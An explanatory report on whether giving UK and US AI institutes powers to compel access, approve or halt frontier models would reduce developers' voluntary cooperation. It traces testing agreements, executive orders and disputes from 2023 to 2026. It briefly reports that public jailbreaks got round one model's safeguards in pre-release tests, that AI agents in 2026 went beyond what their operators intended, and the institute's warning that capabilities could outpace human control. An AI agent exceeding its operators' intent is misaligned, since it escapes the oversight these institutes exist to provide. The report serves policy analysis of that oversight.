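# Whether enforcement powers would end frontier developers' voluntary cooperation with AI institutes

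## What AI institutes do, and which powers are in dispute

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The UK institute began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The US institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

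Both institutes test models that the public cannot yet use. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share these models voluntarily. No statute required them to give access when they began doing so. During 2026, legislators in both countries proposed powers to compel access and to keep a model off the market or shut it down. It is uncertain how open the companies would remain if an institute, or another public body acting on its findings, held such powers.

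*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared three of the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and found that all were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

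### Why governments wanted their own testers

The minister who introduced that founding paper called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment", and she gave the new institute the mission of minimising surprise. Behind the phrase lay a practical complaint. Most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that had built them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. (An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Evaluators might set it tasks in hacking or biology, or attack its safeguards to see whether they hold.)

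The UK government argued that only governments can test whether a model gives real help to somebody building a weapon, because the answer depends partly on knowledge that governments keep secret. It also wanted a new channel for sharing information, because developers had no clear way to tell the state what they were seeing, and competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. It said the institute could serve as a trusted go-between, with all of this "on a voluntary basis".

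The US institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, and its task was to develop tests and guidelines. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Other governments copied the model, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten more countries with similar bodies.

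### The value of an early look

Testing a model before release lets the developer repair its safeguards before the public has access. For example, evaluators might find that the model will coach a novice through a dangerous procedure if the request is phrased a certain way. If they found this a week after release, people might already have exploited it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests.

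The difference is greater for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall the copies. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes such models as difficult to control once released.

Early testing also gives people other than the developer time to prepare. A model that is good at finding security holes can help both attackers and defenders, so defenders need a head start to install fixes. Even a few weeks matter because models are improving quickly. Britain's minister for AI told Parliament that in the UK institute's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

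Even a test just before release may come late. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their operators intended in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute reported. In October the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that risks were now emerging during development. The next month it told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to MPs, and the committee's chair published the exchange (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If the institute is right, the most useful time to test a model can be well before its launch, when only the developer knows there is something to test.

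### What developers give, and how access differs from candour

The most visible form of cooperation is access to models. An institute can test the version customers will get, but when the safeguards make that version refuse a request, evaluators learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. So they also want a version with the safeguards weakened or removed. Developers "frequently" supply one, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026. By then the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

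Developers can also share their own test results, which may cover months of work that an outside team could not repeat in a few weeks. They can lend engineers who helped build the model. If the model fails at a hacking task, these engineers are well placed to tell evaluators whether it is unable to do the task or was given the wrong tools. Evaluators who mistake the wrong tools for inability will underestimate the model, a danger the UK government listed in 2023 as the "evaluation-capability gap".

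Developers also give warnings that nobody requested. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government before telling the public. An institute could hardly have asked for that finding, because it would have had to know that it existed.

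Warnings of this sort depend on candour, meaning a developer's willingness to tell an institute things, including bad news, that it was not asked for or could have withheld. Access is easier to define. A legislature can specify in a statute which model a developer must provide, by what date and with which safeguards off, and a court can check whether the developer complied. A developer can provide access without candour, or candour without access. One company might deliver every model on time but answer each question as narrowly as its lawyers allow, leaving evaluators to find the model's most serious problems themselves. Another might volunteer an alarming result about a model it has no intention of handing over. Evidence that a law secured access therefore does not show how the law affected candour.

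### Five rungs of power

The powers under discussion form a ladder, from a request that a developer may decline to an order that takes its product away.

Both countries' arrangements began with a *request*. The most elaborate version is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", and officials design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Giving access carries some risk, because it lets people outside the company reach its most valuable asset. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order provides for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk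 and intellectual property. Developers can legally refuse, but a legal commentary on Mondaq warns that refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation, so the scheme may in practice come close to compulsory.

Under a *duty to report*, the law requires a developer to tell a public body certain things, such as test results or serious incidents, even if nobody asks. The developer does not have to hand over its model or delay its launch. However, a report may reach a prosecutor, a rival or a newspaper, and leaving something out becomes an offence. The size of the risk to the developer depends on how the law is drafted. A legislature can include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish a company, within stated limits, based on what it reported itself.

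*Compelled access* is a legal power to require a developer to hand over a model or information for testing. A draft order that Trump rejected on 21 May 2026 would have required a 90-day review before release, according to the technology news site The Next Web. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes bills in Congress that would also make testing before deployment mandatory for certain models. The developer would lose control over when testing happens, which version the evaluators see and perhaps who they are, but it would still decide whether to release the model. Delay could harm developers most. On the UK institute's measure, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled in five months, so a model held back for 90 days might be outdated by the time it was released. Not every developer objects to mandatory testing, however.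 When Trump's order came out, OpenAI called for the US institute to conduct mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release, the news site The Decoder reported.

With *binding approval*, a developer may not release a model until a public body has agreed. The evaluators' findings can therefore prevent a launch, as can their doubts or a failure to respond. Trump's order expressly authorises no licensing or preclearance requirement, although his administration had been considering preclearance a month earlier, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators revived the idea of blocking releases in a draft bill, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A power to block amounts to binding approval if the developer has to wait for permission, but belongs one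 rung higher if the developer may release unless the government intervenes.

That top rung is a *halt power*, a legal power to stop or restrict a model before or after its release. A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The developer could lose a product that already earns money, and its customers could lose a tool they have built on. A halt power is the most forceful of the powers but probably not the most intrusive from day to day, because it could go unused for years, while an approval rule affects every model it covers. It is also weak against open-weight models, because copies keep running on other people's machines.

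"Enforcement" covers the last four rungs, everything above a request, and its effects may differ from one rung to another. The prediction that developers would stop volunteering bad news could be right about binding approval but wrong about a duty to report. If a launch needs approval, sharing an awkward result can stop it. If developers only have a duty to report, the result can't stop the launch and hiding it is an offence, so they may have more reason to share it. Legislators can also grant some of these powers without the others. The MPs' report lists ten gaps in British law, with separate entries for model access, safety evidence before release, incident reporting and the power to halt, and Parliament could require incident reporting while leaving the other gaps open.

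### The dispute

In early December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and for such testing to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such legislation a day later. He argued that if Britain legislated alone, it could be cut off from technology developed overseas, a concern about losing products as much as tests. The MPs on the committee hold that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release, nor disclosure of incidents, nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The UK institute wrote in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements.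 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews in September, and left open whether to turn it into law "over time". These exchanges and the wider debate include three positions. The first is that a power of approval would make developers share less and share it later. The second is that access based on goodwill is too easily lost to justify forgoing enforcement powers to protect it. The third is that testing and enforcement should be kept in separate bodies, so that developers can keep talking freely to the testers.

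## The American testing agreements from 2024 to 2026

### The memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced its first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do without legally binding them. According to NIST, the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

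NIST kept the memoranda private because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The public therefore can't tell which models count as major, how long before a launch a company should hand one over, or how either side can end the arrangement. If a company supplied a model two days before release, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had honoured its memorandum. The secrecy probably made the agreements easier to sign. When California was considering its own law on frontier models, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreements and wrote that such testing should happen "at a national level".

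### The first joint tests

The US and UK institutes, then known as US AISI and UK AISI, jointly tested two models in 2024: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both times the testers had access for "a limited period" and gave the developer their findings before the launch.

The institutes spent much of that period preparing. For the Anthropic model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe running draft tests on a practice set of tasks, then reading the results by hand to find faults that might have held the model back. They corrected the prompts and software before running the full set.

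The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of the 40 public hacking challenges that the US institute set it, close to the best comparison model's 35%. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US institute reported that publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, defeated the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute could also routinely get round them. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology findings.

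Anthropic had these findings when it released the model. The institutes had no power to object, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". But they published the findings four weeks after the launch, and Anthropic kept working with them. So testers who depend on a company's goodwill can still publish unwelcome findings about its product. This case tested that goodwill only mildly, because the institutes added that other companies' safeguards had the same weakness.

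The o1 test went less smoothly. US AISI and UK AISI received an early version without all the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Some problems remained after a full run, so they made more fixes and ran everything again. According to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped the US institute. The model solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, and it solved three cryptography problems that no other model had.

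The testers measured a version of o1 that differed from the one the public received. They made no claims about any other version, and said that a version better at using tools might score higher. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

A legal right to the model might have produced better tests. The institutes wrote that more time and greater resources would have allowed firmer conclusions, and a legislature can set a minimum testing period. But the earlier testers get a model, the less it resembles the finished product, unless the developer finishes it and then waits to release it. A law that guaranteed testers a month with the final version would therefore delay launches, which is the burden developers are likely to resist most.

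### New names and renegotiated terms

The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name in 2025. Axios had reported that the institute was likely to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration. But testing continued, and on 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These brought the number of developers with agreements to five, as a spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running under updated memoranda.

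NIST presented the agreements as safety research in 2024 but as national security testing in 2026, when it said they would also help give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Evaluators from across the government could now take part, and the agreements supported testing in classified environments. The older agreements had also changed to reflect the administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

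OpenAI and Anthropic thus accepted new terms from a government with different priorities, though no law obliged them to. This is some evidence that voluntary access can survive some changes in the relationship. It also means an administration can change the purpose of the testing without asking Congress.

The institute has been less stable than its agreements. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director in April 2026 but was reportedly out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence",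 according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), and by October the institute had its third name.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the institute to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but the institute was still not publishing in November. By August OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which suggests that the company did not regard the testers as a burden.

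Keeping test results unpublished could increase or reduce developers' candour. A developer may find it easier to admit a problem to testers who won't publish it. But the joint reports of 2024 let outsiders see which version a developer had supplied and what was wrong with it. For the American tests of late 2026, the public has to rely on company announcements and anonymous sources.

### Executive Order 14409

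Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, twelve days after calling off the signing of an earlier version. According to TechTarget, a previous draft had reportedly allowed up to 90 days for government review. Section 3 of the signed order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers and to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. That process would set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

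Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power or water systems.

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its planned release to the other trusted partners. If those partners then have the model for two weeks, the government could see it six weeks before the public does. News reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), often described the window as a month before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still be within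 the terms of the order.

The order also shifted influence away from the US institute, which it does not mention. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. Developers therefore gained a second route into government, which led to the security agencies and covered only hacking.

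Section 3(c) of the order reassured the industry. It prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new models. The clause covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws and states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If an agency used an older statute to keep a model off the market, the developer could not rely on section 3(c) to stop it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the clause more broadly, as a general assurance.

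Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) said that the framework could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight". It advised developers to consider whether their launch schedules should allow up to 30 days for government access, even though participation was voluntary.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

That same month, the Commerce Department used one of the government's older powers, export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. It placed them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic revoked access to both. Forlini (2026) writes in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government effectively took the models off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again.

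Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman and, according to a source who spoke to Axios, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

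OpenAI agreed. Altman told employees in a memo that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model", and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July.

Although this was formally a request, the weakest kind of power, it came close to binding approval because officials decided who could have the model and a cabinet secretary expected agencies to sign off on it. This happened within weeks of an order that disclaimed preclearance.

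The episode bears on the fear that government power makes developers hide things. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and had let the White House preview what the new model could do. Officials based their request on what they learned this way. A rival might conclude that it should show the government less, or show it later.

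But a rival could also compare the two companies. Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, whereas OpenAI accepted a short delay. If a government can pull a model after launch, a developer has good reason to hear officials' objections beforehand. In July, Google disclosed that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch, Forlini reports. That fits this second reading, although Google had already agreed to pre-release testing in May. Two cases are too few to show which lesson the industry drew, especially as the account of OpenAI's early cooperation comes from one unnamed source.

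### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of frontier models' offensive capabilities. On 4 August officials discussed the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but they did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only companies invited into the process would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

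It is unclear how the framework treats open-weight models. The order contains no exemption for them. Axios' sources said that open-source models came up at the August meeting, but did not say what officials had decided. This matters because the scheme relies on releasing a model in stages, and no stages remain to control once a developer publishes the weights.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies to obtain the framework, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later, CBS News reported that the document was still secret. The government then released 132 pages of records. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who saw them, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Around the start of November,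 the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There may be good reasons to classify the tests, since developers could train for a published hacking benchmark and attackers could learn from it. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the procedure. Without its text, outsiders, including companies that have not joined, cannot check how the government protects a developer's secrets or whether turning down a request has consequences.

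### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

In September, Trump and AI company leaders signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and said they would give the staff who oversee this enough authority. They also agreed to assessments by independent outsiders and to progress reviews by an independent committee of each company's board.

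Trump called the commitment "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. As Duball describes the four points, they concern the companies' own controls and outside auditors, and give government testers no new access. In that respect the Joint Commitment is weaker than a memorandum with the US institute, which would notice if a company failed to deliver a promised model.

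The lists of participants also differ, since each company in a voluntary system can choose which promises to make. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not among the signatories that Duball names. Meta and Nvidia signed the commitment but were not among the five developers with announced testing agreements in May.

### Whether a request from this government is voluntary

OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, because no statute required the limits and the executive order gave officials no new power to impose them.

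A refusal can have practical as well as legal consequences, however, and OpenAI had just seen how serious they could be. Neither Axios nor Forlini links the export controls on Anthropic to any refusal to cooperate, so there is no basis for calling them retaliation. But the controls showed that the Commerce Department was able and willing to take a frontier model off the market at short notice, and any company that later received a request from the same administration would know this. Axios' source denied that the government was taking a heavier hand and attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. That may well have been the motive, but it does little to change the risk a company faces when deciding whether to refuse.

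The US institute also has close ties to the offices involved. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to help him manage the institute. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their offices are the two that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Under the plan reported in October, three senior institute officials would move to the White House and report to both men.

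The institute still has no enforcement powers of its own. But a developer that shows it an unreleased model must now assume that what the testers learn may reach people who can ask for a delay, and a department that can do more than ask. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to favour the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. A developer deciding whether to volunteer bad news has more reason to care about who will hear it than about either of these possibilities.

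Developers have kept cooperating so far, and none of the five is known to have withdrawn from its agreement since June. In December OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had felt the most pressure, took their cryptographic findings to the government first. They were clearly candid with a government that could coerce them, but they had little to lose because the flaws were in other people's cryptography. It would be harder for a developer to warn that one of its own models was unfit for release, and if it withheld that warning, outsiders would probably never know.

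The American experience since June 2026 is therefore better evidence of how developers behave under informal pressure than of how they behave when they are free to refuse. It also changes the comparison that opponents of enforcement powers need to make. In the United States, a power of approval would now replace an arrangement in which officials can already hold up a launch without published criteria, a deadline or a route of appeal, rather than one based purely on goodwill. A statute could provide all three, but it would apply to every covered model, whereas the informal requests have so far been rare. OpenAI appears to dislike the present arrangement. Altman wrote in his memo that the company would work with the government and others in the industry on "a more sustainable approach for future releases".

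## How the British institute gets access to unreleased models

Britain had a promise of early access more than a year before the American institute signed its first agreements. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told London Tech Week that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). Britain did not have an institute yet, only a task force that Sunak was funding with £100 million. "Early" access suggests access before launch, but a company could also keep the promise by giving British researchers priority over other outsiders after its model had gone on sale.

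### What the companies promised at Bletchley Park

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the end, he announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test "the safety of new AI models before they are released".

The documents published that day are more cautious. The UK government's press release (2023) announced a "ground-breaking plan" on testing. According to the release, governments and companies had "recognised" that both had a crucial role in testing the next generation of models before and after deployment, including by working together on tests for capabilities that might harm national security, safety or society. They also agreed that governments had a role in seeing that external testing took place. The formal record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a statement by the summit's chair. It lists ten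 countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and begins by stating that they recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together.

A company that recognises governments have a role in testing commits itself to much less than handing over its next model. This wording specifies no model, date or government. A company that showed its next model only to the US government could fairly have said a government had tested it. Sunak's own sentence was much closer to a promise of access, and people later judged the companies by his sentence.

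### The missing access of 2024

A few months later, Politico reported that most of the companies had not shared their models with the UK institute before deployment. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, said in its newsletter's summary of the report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so, and that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the Center called the most powerful language model available to the public.

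Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He had a point, since the institute was only months old and had to build its tests while the companies kept to their launch dates. But these difficulties would more easily justify a short or late test than no test at all.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the complaint. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee believed the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for the testing that was meant to be a focus of its work. The MPs considered any refusal a breach of the Bletchley agreement. The committee's announcement, carried by Wired-Gov, called on the next government to name the developers that had refused and "report their justification for refusing".

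According to Computer Weekly, the MPs' committee was raising concerns about what Politico had reported, so its report doesn't independently confirm Politico's story. The public evidence that companies withheld access in early 2024 therefore comes largely from one news report. That news report may have been incomplete, because a developer that lets the institute test an unannounced model has commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

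The first pre-release test that a developer is known to have confirmed was of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the UK institute had completed its tests and shared the results with the US institute. The two institutes had signed a partnership that April, but the US institute had no agreement with Anthropic until August. Giving the UK institute access therefore also meant that the US institute received the results, and Anthropic evidently didn't mind, since it announced this itself.

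Anthropic went from reportedly withholding its models to publicly sharing one within months, without Parliament passing a law. Bad publicity may have pushed the company, or the practical problems Clark described may have taken that long to solve, and the dates fit either explanation.

In 2025 Time magazine established that Google DeepMind had not given the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before releasing it that March. A spokesperson told the magazine that the company had shared the model with the institute, but this was not access before deployment. The campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter asking Google to clarify its commitment. Its signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

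The one company that Politico had credited with keeping the promise failed to keep it for a major model a year later, while a company it had criticised was cooperating. Access seems to have varied by model as well as by company. If enforcement powers made developers less forthcoming, the loss would have to be measured against this patchy record, in which a company could skip a test and the public might learn of it months later from a journalist.

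### What the testers receive

The institute's coverage has grown since then. In October 2025 an MP asked how mandatory testing before deployment would affect risks to the public. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, answered that the institute tested models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with leading developers and had tested more than 30 since its founding (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In May 2026 a minister told MPs that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to the parliamentary record on Westminster Brief.

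These are the government's two broadest claims about access. The total of 30 combines tests done before release, which depend on the developer's cooperation, with tests done afterwards, when the institute could often have used the model like any other customer. "Engaged with" could mean anything from weeks of testing to a briefing.

The minister's example in May was Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. He confirmed that the institute had engaged with Anthropic on it before deployment. To judge how good the access was, an MP would also need to know which version the testers had, how long they had it and whether the safeguards were finished. The joint test of OpenAI's o1, on an early version that struggled with its tools, would also have counted as engagement before deployment. (In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a successor, Mythos 5.1, from the institute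 in line with a White House request, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.)

Evaluators can have good access to a finished model without seeing its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed evaluators for *Safety first?* and reported that without this data they can observe how a model behaves but find it very hard to judge whether it has dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to look for. They also can't tell whether the developer could have prevented a problem at the start. For example, a model might fail a set of questions about viruses. If the testers knew that the developer had removed virology papers from the training data, they could attribute the failure to missing knowledge and ask how easily someone might add it back. Otherwise, they might conclude that the model was bad at biology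 or that they had asked the questions badly.

Many of the evaluators interviewed also thought that current testing practices suited companies better than regulators or the public. Companies have commercial reasons to focus on performance and on failures that would embarrass them. A state-funded institute is less affected by these incentives because it can choose its own tests. But it still relies on the company for the model, and the company can decline a test that needs unusual access, such as seeing the training data, while still cooperating in general.

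The institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source, so a developer can study it before deciding whether to let the institute run it on an unreleased model, although the most sensitive test questions can stay secret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, including some in the United States.

### Where the findings go

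Developers saw the results of the 2024 joint tests before launch. The UK government also intended a wider audience, writing in the institute's 2023 founding paper that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. It would also share results with other countries where a model was going to be deployed, if it could do so safely and securely.

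That wording gives the institute wide discretion over what to publish. In 2024 it published its findings on Anthropic's safeguards but not its findings on biology, presumably because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help someone intent on harm.

The list of recipients also suggests that talking to the institute can already have regulatory consequences for a developer. From the beginning, the government told companies that findings could reach regulators and that the institute's work would inform Britain's regulatory framework for AI. Developers that gave access knew, or could have known, that they might be supplying evidence for rules that would later bind them. This evidently did not stop them from cooperating at least some of the time, though distant and undefined rules are much less threatening than an official who can block next month's launch.

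Under the plans in the same paper, the institute would help set up a clear process for companies to disclose information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety, where existing regulators did not provide one. The government said that several of its information-sharing ideas had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. British law compels nuclear operators and food businesses to report certain dangers, but the government kept the institute's own channels voluntary.

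### Why the institute is not a regulator

The institute's website describes it as "a research organisation" within the government's science and technology department. The government's description has changed little since 2023, despite two changes of prime minister.

The institute does not certify models as safe, partly because testing has limits. Its founding paper acknowledged that evaluations might not reveal everything a model could do or establish that its safeguards worked. Certifying models on such evidence would give them state approval without confirming that they were safe. If a certified model then caused harm, the developer could cite the certificate in its defence. The government therefore left developers responsible for testing their own systems and making them safe, and asked the institute to provide an outside check and an early warning.

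Narayan gave another reason in April 2026, when an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the government wanted the vast majority of AI systems regulated "at the point of use", with the institute building up evidence on the risks to inform government decisions. Under this approach, a medical regulator would deal with AI in a hospital and a financial regulator with AI in a bank. It works less well for an unreleased frontier model, which has no point of use yet. If such a model could help someone attack a power station, no sector's regulator would have had a chance to examine it. The institute can examine the model before release, but only if the developer agrees.

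Neither reason depends on whether developers would resent compulsion. The limits of testing would make certification risky even if every company welcomed it, and the case for regulating at the point of use rests on where rules work best. The two reasons also apply to different powers. Doubts about the science are a strong argument against binding approval, because the approving body would have to decide whether a model was safe enough, but a much weaker one against compelled access, which requires no such judgment.

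A further obstacle is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges this, though it wants statutory powers of access. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would find it harder to enforce a demand for access to an unreleased model held only on a server in California.

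The institute has no say over releases, so it can respond to a launch it considers unwise only by persuasion. It can press the developer, alert ministers or publish its findings. Its most prominent warning so far is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which its directors set out their concerns on 29 November. The government published the letter the next day. The directors told Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

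The quoted passages concern the whole industry, so no single company had much reason to take offence and withdraw its models. A letter declaring one developer's next model unfit for release would strain that developer's goodwill far more. The company would still decide whether to release the model, though ministers could try to persuade it not to. Burnham's office said that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and that he planned to speak to Altman.

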